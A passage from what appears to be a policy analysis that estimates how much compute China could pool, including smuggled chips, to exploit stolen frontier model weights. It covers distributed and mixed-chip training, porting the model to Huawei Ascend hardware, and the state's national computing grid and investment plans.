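where S is the national stock, f is the pooled fraction, and e is an efficiency factor, which is below 1 because scattered and mixed chips lose some of their speed when they work together. If a rival has compute L, the project matches it when P equals L. The fraction it needs is therefore

f = L / (e × S)

If this fraction is above 100%, the country cannot match the rival even by pooling every chip it has.

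By the ownership count, S is 1.0 million H100e. If the state pools 90% of this stock at an efficiency of 0.8, the project has 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.0 million, or 0.72 million H100e. That is 41% of OpenAI's compute and 12% of the five developers' total. At that efficiency, China would need to pool 218% of its stock to match OpenAI.

Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips raises S to 1.86 million and P to 1.34 million. P is then 77% of OpenAI's compute and 22% of the five developers' total. At the top of the smuggling range, S is 2.8 million and P is 2.02 million, 16% more than OpenAI's compute. The table gives the fraction of its stock that China would have to pool to match each developer, with efficiency at 0.8 throughout.

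| Rival | Rival's compute, million H100e | S = 1.0 million | S = 1.86 million | S = 2.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 218% | 117% | 78% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 198% | 106% | 71% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 149% | 80% | 53% |
| Meta | 1.00 | 125% | 67% | 44% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 77% | 41% | 27% |
| All five | 6.13 | 766% | 412% | 274% |

Without smuggled chips, a pooled China could match only the smallest of the five US developers. With the median estimate of smuggled chips, it could match Anthropic by pooling four fifths of its stock but would fall somewhat short of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It could not come close to the five combined in any of these cases.

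The estimates for the American companies are uncertain enough to change the order. OpenAI's 90% range is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e, and a Chinese project with 1.34 million would be slightly ahead of the low end. China also compares better on research compute alone. About half of OpenAI's compute serves users, so a Chinese project with no customers would have 83% of OpenAI's research compute on the lowest count of China's chips, and about one and a half times as much with the median number of smuggled chips.

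Counting only chips in use would instead lower China's compute relative to OpenAI's. The Chinese figures count chips that companies have bought, while OpenAI's covers only data centres already running, and new chips take weeks or months to install. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, between 12 and 16 million were operating. If the same proportion applied in China, the lowest count would fall to between 0.6 and 0.8 million, and the pooled project would have 25% to 33% of OpenAI's compute. The adjustment is probably smaller, because China's stock has grown more slowly than the world's, so less of it is new.

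With the shares in *AI 2027*, the same assumptions give the project 7.2% of the world's compute in August 2027, which is 36% of OpenBrain's compute and about a tenth of what all American companies have. With the 15% share in *Why America Wins*, the project has 10.8% of the world's compute, or between 54% and 72% of the leading American company's. China's share in *AI 2027* is close to the new customs-based count, so the strongest current evidence does not suggest that *AI 2027* underestimated China's chips.

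### A moving target

A year earlier, China could probably have matched OpenAI by pooling its chips. OpenAI had about 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024, and a country could have matched that by pooling a stock of about 540,000 on the same terms. China probably had at least that many, because its companies had already made most of the legal purchases in Zakaria's count and smugglers had brought in perhaps 159,000 H100e more. OpenAI more than quadrupled its compute over the next year.

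OpenAI's plans imply that it will roughly quadruple its compute again in 2026, to about 7 million H100e. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei, China's largest domestic source of new chips, will produce 1.5 million chips that year, equivalent to 880,000 H100e. It forecasts that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100e, which is more compute than all the leading chip suppliers together had sold by the end of 2025.

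If Huawei's whole output were added to the stock of 1.86 million, China would have about 2.74 million H100e at the end of 2026. Pooling on the same terms would give the project 1.97 million, or 28% of OpenAI's compute, down from 77% a year before. China would need a stock of nearly 10 million for the project to match OpenAI. These figures exclude new smuggling, legal imports and other Chinese chipmakers, which would have to supply the missing 7 million or so.

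Huawei's main near-term constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor and joined to it by thousands of fine connections. With slower memory, an AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

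The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) already affects what Huawei makes. Of the 1.5 million chips forecast for 2026, half use a slower kind of memory, 430,000 depend on the old stockpile and smuggled memory, 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM, and only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would reach roughly 1 million H100 equivalents a year by 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's.

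Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei could smuggle in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as it gets from Chinese factories in 2028, it would make about 11 million H100e that year, or 11% of Nvidia's output. By then, the weakness of its processors would matter more than the shortage of memory. American controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Chinese factories cannot fit as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's supplier in Taiwan can.

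The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar result with more generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei makes. It supposes 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and still finds that Huawei's total computing power falls from 4% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster.

Legal imports could increase China's supply more quickly. Washington has approved sales of Nvidia's H200, which does about as much arithmetic as an H100, but King reports a cap of 75,000 chips per customer. Ten customers buying the maximum would add 750,000 H100e, almost as much as Huawei's output for 2026. But shipments had stalled while Beijing encouraged companies to buy Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*.

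### From compute to the speed of research

A project with 41% of a rival's compute could do research at more than 41% of the rival's speed, because research also needs labour, which automated researchers can supply. How much more depends on how easily labour can replace compute.

Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A common one is

R = [½ × C^r + ½ × N^r]^(1/r)

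where R is the speed of research, C is the compute available for experiments, N is the amount of research labour, and r sets how easily one input can replace the other. The usual measure of that ease is the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r). When the elasticity is close to 0, researchers without compute are useless, like drivers without cars. When it is high, extra researchers can make up for most of the missing experiments by thinking harder about the ones they run. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × N.

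If the leader's compute and labour are both set to 1, its speed is also 1. The thief can probably match the leader's labour. If the leader runs its automated researchers on 6% of its compute, as in Dean's forecast, a thief with 41% as much compute could run as many copies by using about 15% of its own. The table gives the thief's speed with matched labour, as a percentage of the leader's. The last column gives the labour the thief would need to match the leader's speed with 41% of the leader's compute.

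| Elasticity | Speed with 41% of the compute | Speed with 77% of the compute | Labour needed to match the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 41% | 77% | impossible |
| 0.5 | 58% | 87% | impossible |
| 1 | 64% | 88% | 2.4 times the leader's |
| 2 | 67% | 88% | 1.8 times the leader's |

If the thief instead runs only 41% as many researchers, its speed is 41% at every elasticity, because both inputs shrink in the same proportion.

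The evidence on the true elasticity is poor. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted functions of this kind to figures on staff and compute at four AI companies, and got opposite answers from two reasonable versions. In the first, labour replaced compute easily. In the second, which took account of realistic experiments needing more compute as frontier models grow, labour could hardly replace compute at all. Four companies over about a decade provide too little data to choose between the two versions.

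Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has argued for the more optimistic view. Researchers short of compute can run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. The objection is that some techniques work in small models but fail in large ones, so a project without enough compute for large tests will sometimes pursue the wrong idea.

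*Why America Wins* takes a position between the two. Its 25-fold speed-up from a thousandfold increase in talent is close to the 32-fold speed-up the formula above gives when the elasticity is 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour could more than double the speed of research, and with an elasticity of 2, the same thousandfold increase would speed it up more than 260 times. The elasticity therefore greatly affects how fast AI research could go. It matters much less to how the thief compares with the leader than the number of smuggled chips does, because both have the same automated researchers.

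China's mix of chips may be better suited to running automated researchers than to running experiments. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count for only 224,000 H100e because their arithmetic is slow. But their memory is fast, and Zakaria considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 for running a finished model. A pooled project could therefore run more automated researchers than its total in H100e suggests. If the elasticity is 1 or higher, the extra researchers would recover some of the lost speed, but if it is close to 0, they would mostly wait for experiments to finish.

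Stealing the weights brings the thief up to the stolen model's level once, after which each project advances at its own speed. With 41% of the leader's compute, equal labour and an elasticity of 1, the thief makes about 7.7 months of the leader's progress in a year, leaving it 4.3 months behind. If labour cannot replace compute, it ends the year 7 months behind. With 77% of the compute, the lag is between 1.4 and 2.8 months. These figures assume that both speeds stay constant. That assumption favours the thief, because the leader's automated researchers will get better as its models improve, and its advantage in chips will also widen at the growth rates expected for 2026.

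## Whether scattered and mixed chips can work as one project

The calculations above assumed that a pooled Chinese project's scattered and mixed chips would run at an efficiency of 0.8. How well that assumption holds depends on the task, because some AI tasks need thousands of chips to exchange data many times a second, while others need them to exchange almost nothing.

### What each kind of work needs from the network

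Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text, needs the most communication. A frontier model is far too large for one chip, so engineers divide the work in several ways at once, as Tang, Li and colleagues explain in *H2* (2025). In tensor parallelism, neighbouring chips split each calculation and must combine their results twice in every layer before starting the next. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips handles a few layers and passes its results to the next group. In data parallelism, each group trains a full copy of the model on different text, and the groups average their proposed changes to the weights after every step.

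According to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, links inside a server carry hundreds of gigabytes a second and links between servers carry tens. Ordinary connections between sites are far slower. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates that a business internet connection of 10 gigabits a second (Gbps) could carry one update a second only for models of up to 560 million weights, which are tiny by current standards.

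Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever worked. The attempts don't depend on one another, so they can run anywhere. Those sites need updated weights from time to time, but a 5-terabyte copy of the ten-trillion-weight model described earlier would take about 13 minutes to cross a 50 Gbps link, and the attempts come back as text. Updating the weights still takes a tightly connected cluster.

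Generating synthetic training data needs even less communication between sites, because a site receives the weights once and then sends back text. Small experiments fit inside one site, although researchers comparing two ideas would want to test both on the same make of chip, since different chips round numbers differently. Automated researchers exchange only text and code. However, each instance needs closely linked chips, so a site too small to hold the whole model cannot run one.

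| Work | What passes between sites | Suits scattered sites? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Changes to the whole model, every few seconds | Only with dedicated fibre or newer methods |
| Reinforcement learning: attempts | New weights now and then, text in return | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning: changing the weights | Changes to the whole model | Best at one site |
| Synthetic data | Weights once, then text | Yes |
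| Small experiments | Code and results | Yes |
| Automated researchers | Weights once, then text and code | Yes, where a site can hold the model |

A thief with scattered chips could therefore do most things with a stolen model except train a large successor quickly. That includes much of AI research, since Denain and Wu found that final training runs use only a minority of research compute. Some of the rest, though, goes to trial runs that also need large clusters.

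### Training across distant sites

Distant data centres can share a large pretraining run if someone pays for the cables between them. Epoch AI analysed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 American sites along 4,800 km of fibre. The model has 72 trillion weights, and each training step takes about 5 seconds. To add no more than 5% to the training time, the sites must exchange their updates in a quarter of a second. Data volume is a bigger obstacle than distance. A signal crosses the network in 24 milliseconds, but each link has to carry 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The network would still cost only about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

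Google DeepMind has tested a method, Decoupled DiLoCo, that needs much less network capacity. Each site trains its own copy of the model and sends a central server one twenty-fourth of the weights at every step. The server merges whatever has arrived and sends the result back, without waiting for slow or broken sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the team trained a 12-billion-weight model across four American regions over links of 2–5 Gbps. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gbps, compared with 198 Gbps for conventional training.

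In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) trained a 5-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Their model averaged 69.8 on text tests, almost matching the 70.1 averaged by a conventionally trained one.

Another of their experiments is closer to pooling. They trained a small model on a fixed base of chips and, for half of the work, added extra chips numbering three times the base. Training took 62% as long as with the base alone, which is almost exactly what perfect use of the extra chips would give. Conventional training with the same extra chips took 80% as long. A state could use idle chips in this way at night, when chatbots and shopping sites are quiet. But every site has to hold and train a full copy of the model, which rules out small clusters. A ten-trillion-weight model is also about 800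 times as large as the biggest one Google reports training this way.

Chinese engineers have their own reasons to link distant computing centres. 梁, 杨 and colleagues point out in *广域长距离高性能传输技术研究与讨论* that chip controls limit what any single Chinese centre can hold, and that the country's clusters are scattered. They tested transfers over a live 2,100 km route from Shenzhen to Zhongwei in the north-west.

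According to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*, the state-owned operator China Telecom has announced a test in which it trained a 177-billion-weight model on 1,024 chips over a 500 km loop of fibre between Beijing and Tianjin. The run reached 97–99% of the performance of a single data centre, and the link carried 3.2 terabits a second.

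In Epoch AI's calculation, traffic between sites grows with the size of the model, so a ten-trillion-weight model would need links of about 0.8 petabits a second. If Google's method reduced that as much as it did in the simulation, about 3.5 terabits a second would be enough, which is close to the capacity China Telecom had. It is unknown whether the reduction would hold for a model that large.

The best-known Chinese claim, repeated in news reports around the world, is that the China Environment for Network Innovation, a test network linking 40 cities, pools computing power over 2,000 km at 98% of the efficiency of one data centre. China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025) reports that the network passed its national acceptance review in December 2025. The 98% figure appears in *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (金, 2025), an article in the state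 newspaper Science and Technology Daily, which says that pooling "can reach" 98% at an equal scale of computing. The article does not give the number of chips, their make, the number of sites or how the efficiency was measured.

Liu Yunjie, who leads the project, said that training a model with hundreds of billions of weights takes over 500,000 steps, each lasting about 16 seconds on the network. Without guaranteed bandwidth, and with other traffic interfering, Liu said, a step takes over 20 seconds longer. This compares the network with a congested link, so it doesn't test the 98% figure. The network's most quoted demonstration, moving 72 terabytes in 1.6 hours instead of 699 days, is less impressive than it sounds because the longer time implies a connection of about 10 megabits a second, slower than many home connections.

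The 98% figure is still plausible, because it agrees with China Telecom's result and with Epoch AI's estimate that a run over good cables would lose less than 5% of its speed. If the chips are identical and the links are dedicated, distance alone would slow a pooled project very little.

### Mixing chips from different makers

China's stock also includes several generations of Nvidia chips, Huawei's Ascends and the products of smaller companies. Tang and colleagues, at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips, 256 from each of four makes. They first measured how fast each make trained the model alone, then compared the mixed cluster's speed with the four speeds added together. When each training step used the same amount of text as in the single-make runs, the mixed cluster reached 77% of the combined speed. When each step used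 four times as much text, to match the fourfold increase in chips, it reached 104%.

The result can exceed 100% because the chips had different weaknesses. Chips with plenty of memory took the early layers, which need more of it, so faster chips with little memory could run at full speed. The higher figure is probably the better guide to a frontier run, where each step uses far more text than in either test.

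However, the comparison starts from the speeds the chips achieved, not their rated speeds. One of the four makes was rated at least one and a half times as fast as another but processed only 69% as much text, because it was short of memory. A national total in H100e is based on rated speed, so it could overstate the computing power the project gets, even before any loss from mixing chips.

Results from smaller tests vary more. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) reports that a mixed system reached up to 98% of the speed of an all-Nvidia system on models with 7 and 8 billion weights. In *HetCCL* (2026), one Nvidia server paired with one from another maker took 7.6% longer per step than two Nvidia servers. A mixed cluster with two servers of each kind was 56% faster than the Nvidia pair alone and 64% faster than the other pair alone, or about 80% of the two pairs' combined speed.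 Doubling the cluster again raised its speed by at most 51%. For such a small model, the losses grew quickly with the number of machines.

| Test | What it spread or mixed | Chips | Model's weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing Telecoms, on China Telecom | 500 km of fibre | 1,024 | 177 billion | 97–99% of one site |
| 金, on the national test network | 2,000 km | Not given | Hundreds of billions | "Can reach" 98% of one site |
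| Tang and colleagues | Four makes | 1,024 | 100 billion | 77–104% of the makes' summed speed |
| *HetCCL* | Two makes | Four servers | 8 billion | About 80% of the makes' summed speed |

An efficiency of 0.8 is near the lower end of these results, so it looks reasonable for large, well-connected clusters, but it may be too high for a whole country. The biggest cluster that Tang and colleagues describe had 2,432 chips, while a pooled project would have hundreds of thousands. All their chips also had fast network connections that the researchers had set up for the purpose. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) observes that real owners' machines sit behind firewalls and run incompatible software that no single operator controls. A government could order the owners to open the firewalls, but replacing the slow cables and rewriting the software would take longer.

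Few of the tests combine distance with mixed chips. *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for combining the two, developed by a Chinese state laboratory and the Shanghai laboratory. *GeoPipe* (2025) spread a job over three data centres, but with only 64 chips, all Ascends.

### Moving a stolen model to Huawei's chips

A stolen model would come from a company that uses Nvidia, Google or Amazon chips. The weights are only numbers, but the software that runs them is written for particular hardware, and much of it would need rewriting for Ascend chips.

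The first difficulty is the format of the numbers. Developers often store weights as 8-bit or 4-bit numbers to save memory. Huawei's new Ascend 950 can calculate with both formats. Its older 910 series handles 8-bit whole numbers but not the 8-bit floating-point numbers that many American models use. Engineers would have to expand those weights to 16 bits, which doubles their memory use, or convert them to whole numbers and check that the model still works as well.

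Chips that share a number format can still produce different answers, because they add numbers in a different order and round at different points. Tang and colleagues trained a 20-billion-weight model for 300 steps on each of their four makes of chip and compared its prediction error with the same model's on an Nvidia A100. The average difference was between 0.4% and 1.2%, which they considered acceptable. A full run has hundreds of thousands of steps, so the test could miss errors that build up slowly.

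The number of chips each copy needs depends on the memory per chip. The 5-terabyte model would take 63 chips with 80 gigabytes each, 79 with 64 gigabytes or 157 with 32 gigabytes, and using more chips means more communication between them.

Writing the low-level code is probably the largest job. A model consists of many basic operations, such as multiplying matrices, and each operation needs a program tuned to the chip. The Shanghai laboratory's shared software layer defines over 300 such operations. Chinese chipmakers also use incompatible software, so developers have to repeat the work for each platform, as the laboratory complains in Huanqiu's *上海人工智能实验室发布《超节点技术体系白皮书》*.

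*AI 2027* allows about a month for all this, with the stolen model's help. Human engineers have had mixed results. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers in its offices, and had gone back to Nvidia for training while it continued to adapt the model to run on Ascend. A year later, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) had trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Ascend. They also found that Chinese frontier training still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in other countries.

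Triolo expects Moonshot and Alibaba to move inference, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to Ascend first, and major pretraining only after Huawei's newest system has proved reliable. A thief would probably follow the same order, so it could start running the stolen model on Ascend well before training a successor there.

Chips will break even if the code improves. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 150,000 has a failure every three and a half minutes. In a simulation by Douillard and colleagues, a conventional run on such a cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work, even if it could continue without the failed chips. With 1.2 million chips the figure fell to 58%, but dividing them into eight independent groups brought it back to 88%. A Shenzhen cluster has 10,000 Chinese-made chips, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P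 AI cluster* (2026). Its builders report 0.3 failures a day per thousand devices, about a ninth of the simulated rate, but their figure covers only the cluster's smaller first phase.

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by linking more of them into one machine. Its CloudMatrix 384, announced in April 2025, links 384 Ascend 910C chips. Roughly three of these match one Nvidia Blackwell chip in rated speed, so the machine is about as fast as 120 Blackwells. Nvidia's comparable system links 72 Blackwells, but the CloudMatrix uses far more electricity for the same work.

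The next system, the Atlas 950, is designed to link up to 8,192 chips across 160 cabinets, and Huawei scheduled the full version for the last quarter of 2026. In July it exhibited a 1,024-chip machine that performs a billion billion 8-bit operations a second, according to 杨 (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*. Each chip is therefore about half as fast as an H100, and the full system equals about 4,000 H100e. On the lowest count of China's chips, the pooled project would have 0.72 million H100e, and supplying that much would take roughly 180 full systems. Graylin thinks this approach works for training but does much less to reduce the cost of running a model. A thief with thousands of automated researchers would use much of its compute to run them.

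### Electricity, building time and whether to move the chips

Putting all the chips at one site would avoid most of the problems of distance. At OpenAI's ratio of 1.9 gigawatts to 1.74 million H100e, 90% of China's domestic stock would need between 1 and 1.8 gigawatts, depending on how many smuggled chips the stock includes. Chinese chips can draw more than twice as much power for the same rated speed, so the site could need close to 4 gigawatts.

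The Tianwan nuclear plant, where *AI 2027* puts its development zone, could supply the 4 gigawatts needed. Its first six reactors have a combined capacity of about 6.6 gigawatts, though homes and factories in eastern China already use the output. Running a 4-gigawatt load all year would use about a third of one per cent as much electricity as China consumes. The site would not have to be next to a power station, because some high-voltage lines of the type China has built carry over 10 gigawatts each, according to Epoch AI.

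Construction would take longer to arrange than power. A cluster in Zhengzhou reached 60,000 Chinese-made chips in April 2026, according to China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026). It had doubled in size in two months, according to South China Morning Post's *China doubles ‘AI for science’ computing scale in two months* (2026). At 30,000 chips every two months, a site would need five years to install 900,000. A government could go faster by fitting out many halls at once, but no Chinese site has yet come near that size with domestic chips. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, puts the time for an American AI data centre at about three years. He gave no estimate for China, joking only that it can "build a hospital in a weekend".

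Moving chips that already work elsewhere has a further cost, because they do nothing while in transit. Suppose a chip has efficiency s where it stands and c at the new site, and the move puts it out of service for D months in a race that lasts T months. Moving it pays only if

c × (T − D) > s × T, or D < T × (1 − s/c)

In a one-year race, moving a chip that works at 80% efficiency in its old place and 100% in the new one is worthwhile only if it is running again within 2.4 months. If good cables already let it work at 97%, the limit is 11 days. Even new chips take weeks or months to install, so the move would often lose more computing than it gained. Distance hardly matters for running automated researchers or generating data, so moving chips for that work would gain almost nothing.

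Small clusters that cannot hold the model or lack a fast connection, by contrast, contribute almost nothing to the project where they are, so almost any move that ends before the race does is worthwhile. A state that wanted the most compute soonest would therefore leave its large clusters in place, gather up the small ones and send newly made chips to the central site. In *AI 2027*, China does much the same with its large clusters and new chips. A government might still concentrate more chips than speed alone would justify to keep the project secret, although this would also leave more of its compute exposed to an attack on one site.

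## What the Chinese state has done so far to coordinate computing power

To pool many owners' chips into one project, a government has to know where the chips are, decide whose work runs on them and control where new ones go. By December 2026 the Chinese state had made the most progress on locating the chips, with a register of roughly two thirds of the country's AI compute. It also had a new market in which owners sell spare time on their machines, and growing influence over which chips new data centres buy. Its published plans do not assign the compute to a single AI developer.

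### From western data centres to a provincial glut

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planner, launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing" in 2022. Most demand for computing comes from the coast, while inland provinces such as Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have cheap power, cool air and spare land. The programme steers construction towards eight hubs and ten clusters of data centres, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. The planners chose the regions and left most of the building to companies, state telecom carriers and local governments. The National Data Administration counted 43.5 billion yuan (about $6 billion) of direct investment in the hubs by mid-2024.

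The finance portal 中财网 reported in November 2026 that the hubs and three regions where planners coordinate computing with the power supply together hold over 70% of the country's AI compute. But each hub is a region with many sites and owners. Guizhou, for example, has more than fifty data centres, and American Affairs puts their combined AI compute at the equivalent of about 47,000 H100s, or fewer than 1,000 per site on average.

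Local governments built far more computing capacity than users wanted. Reuters (2025) reviewed procurement documents and found that state investment in computing centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. A project manager said that investors and local officials had expected government bodies and state firms to buy the capacity. By mid-2025, four people in the industry estimated that only 20–30% of it was in use. More than 100 projects had been cancelled in eighteen months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*, which summarises an MIT Technology Review investigation, reports that over 500 projects were launched in 2023 and 2024 and that more than 150 of them were running. It says up to 80% of the new capacity was unused, a figure that AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) traces to Chinese news outlets. These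 usage figures are estimates by insiders and journalists, and nobody has published a proper measurement.

The NDRC reacted in 2025 with a nationwide assessment. The commission tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small projects. According to Reuters' source, new projects also had to have a customer who had agreed to buy computing power and meet a minimum rate of use.

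Demand for computing power then caught up with supply. Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) reports that Chinese AI services processed over 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, more than 1,000 times as many as two years earlier. By April, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax were short of compute, according to Caixin Global's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026). In January, Zhipu had cut sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of their previous level, and it then raised its prices.

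Idle chips are the easiest for the state to pool. In mid-2025 it could have gathered a good deal of compute without interrupting anyone's service, but a year later it would have had to take chips from companies that were already turning customers away. Some local centres are probably still half empty, but their chips are likely to be the old, isolated or mismatched ones that would be least useful to a frontier project.

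### What the national computing grid does

The national computing grid is largely meant to make the scattered centres more useful. In May 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued an action plan to link computing power. It calls for common standards by 2026 and nationwide links by 2028, and describes the work as market-led. The plan covers "public" computing power, which appears to mean capacity that owners offer to outside users and would exclude a company's private training cluster. In April 2026 a top-level decision placed the grid among six national infrastructure networks, alongside water and electricity, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026).

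Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory, presented a three-stage plan for the grid at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. Gao called the first stage "pooling computing resources nationwide" and said it was about 70% complete, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). The pooling he described consists of entries in a database that updates in real time. In the second stage, over the next five years, the grid should begin to coordinate tasks among selected participants, at first inside companies or between firms that already cooperate. In the last stage, which Gao thought could take one or two decades, tasks would move freely between providers without users knowing where their work runs.

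Official figures allow a rough check on the 70%. In August the National Data Administration said it was monitoring 1,450 exaflops of AI compute, measured in 16-bit operations, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). That is 66% of the 2,185 exaflops the government reported nationwide at the end of June, provided both figures use the same precision. In rated performance, the monitored chips equal about 1.5 million H100e. The November report in 中财网 gives a lower monitored share, about 60%.

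Customers of the grid specify how much computing they need, and an operator finds a centre with spare capacity and charges them for the time. A large site in Zhengzhou uses tens of thousands of Chinese-made chips to process data from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, then sends back the results. Cao Zhiguang, a vice-president at the local arm of the computer maker Sugon, says that moving work between centres and evening out peaks in demand raised the network's use from under 50% to full load. But his company sells this service, and rising demand would have filled some of the machines anyway.

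The older National Supercomputing Internet links more than 30 centres. Its average user draws on about three of them at once, according to 环球网. One customer is a small Beijing company that sells weather forecasts. Officials also promote "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks" that let small businesses buy modest amounts of computing time. A frontier project would instead need one user to draw on nearly all the centres.

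China has not finished building a unified national platform for monitoring and dispatching computing power. The National Data Administration runs a trial platform that more than 20 dispatch operators had joined by late August. Two weeks later, at a conference in Hebei, officials announced nationwide monitoring through the "China Computing Platform", 每经网 reported. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) attributes that announcement to MIIT. The two platforms seem to be separate. In late November, MIIT, the NDRC and the internet regulator issued a joint plan for communications networks that still listed the unified platform as something to build.

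### How far the grid is from one project

The grid adds little to the loosest degree of pooling, the sharing of research results, because it carries customers' jobs and data.

The grid comes closest to the middle degree, in which an official body allocates time on machines that stay with their owners. It has the systems to do this but not the authority. Customers' choices and prices determine whose work runs, and owners choose whether to take part. In 2026, Shanghai's data bureau invited companies to apply by 15 June to supply computing through the city's platform, rather than requisitioning their chips. Applicants had to have good credit, report what they owned and promise a stable service, normally for at least a year.

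In the most complete form of pooling, one organisation holds the chips, sites and staff. The grid has none of these features. Fang Lei, an executive at a computing supplier, told 中国证券报 (2026), a financial newspaper, that users should combine capacity from different suppliers themselves, because they care most about the cost. Fang gave the example of a developer of large models that buys computing from two companies and joins it over a fast private network. Any developer with enough money could pool computing this way.

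The grid would still save a future project time. Officials would start with a current list of chips, which might otherwise take months to compile. They would also have common interfaces, operators experienced in moving jobs, and more than 70 transmission routes between hubs and major regions. Such a network would be best suited to generating data and running automated researchers.

Suppose the state ordered every owner on the register to hand over all its computing time. With the monitored share at 66%, the efficiency of 0.8 used earlier and the end-2025 stock of 1.86 million H100e, the project would have

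0.66 × 0.8 × 1.86 million = 0.98 million H100e

That is 56% of what OpenAI had at the time, or 30% on the lowest estimate of China's chips. Both figures overstate the computing power the project would have, because they are based on owners keeping none for their customers, and because smuggled chips may well be missing from the register.

### The $295 billion plan

Unlike the grid, a plan reported in June 2026 could change who owns China's compute. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reports that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of them and link them into one network by 2028. Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the technology, including the AI chips. Most of the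 money would come from government bonds and state investment funds.

The plan was in early discussion, and Bloomberg's sources said the details could change. The government has since given a larger figure for a wider category. According to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026), an NDRC spokesperson said in July that the country's computing networks would receive 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, mainly from enterprises. The two statements are compatible because Bloomberg's figure leaves out private companies' spending and the state carriers are themselves enterprises. It is unclear from either source whether the 4 trillion yuan includes the reported plan.

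The reported plan would cost 400 billion yuan a year if the spending were spread evenly, more than three times what Alibaba invested in the year to March 2026. At that scale, much of China's new compute would belong to companies that take orders from the government. In *AI 2027*, China pools compute mainly by redirecting new chips, which would be much easier if the state owned them. It is unclear how the network would work with private companies' data centres.

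Chip supply, rather than money, may limit the plan. Huawei's output depends on scarce high-bandwidth memory, so even fully funded state carriers would compete with Alibaba and Tencent for the same chips. The plan calls for about $59 billion a year, while Bloomberg puts leading US companies' 2026 AI spending at $725 billion.

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has set a 2030 target of 9,800 exaflops of AI compute for the whole country. If officials mean 16-bit operations, that equals about 9.9 million H100 equivalents. By comparison, OpenAI's plans imply that it alone will have about 7 million at the end of 2026.

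### Who holds the chips, and what can move them

No public register divides China's chips by owner, but spending gives a rough guide.

| Holder | Sign of scale | Strongest levers |
|---|---|---|
| Private platforms, such as Alibaba and Tencent | Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026 | Limits on chip purchases, regulatory pressure |
| State telecom carriers | China Telecom's spending on computing rose 42% in the first half of 2026 | Ownership, choice of managers |
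| Local governments and their companies | 24.7 billion yuan of state investment in 2024 | Project approval, central funds, officials' careers |

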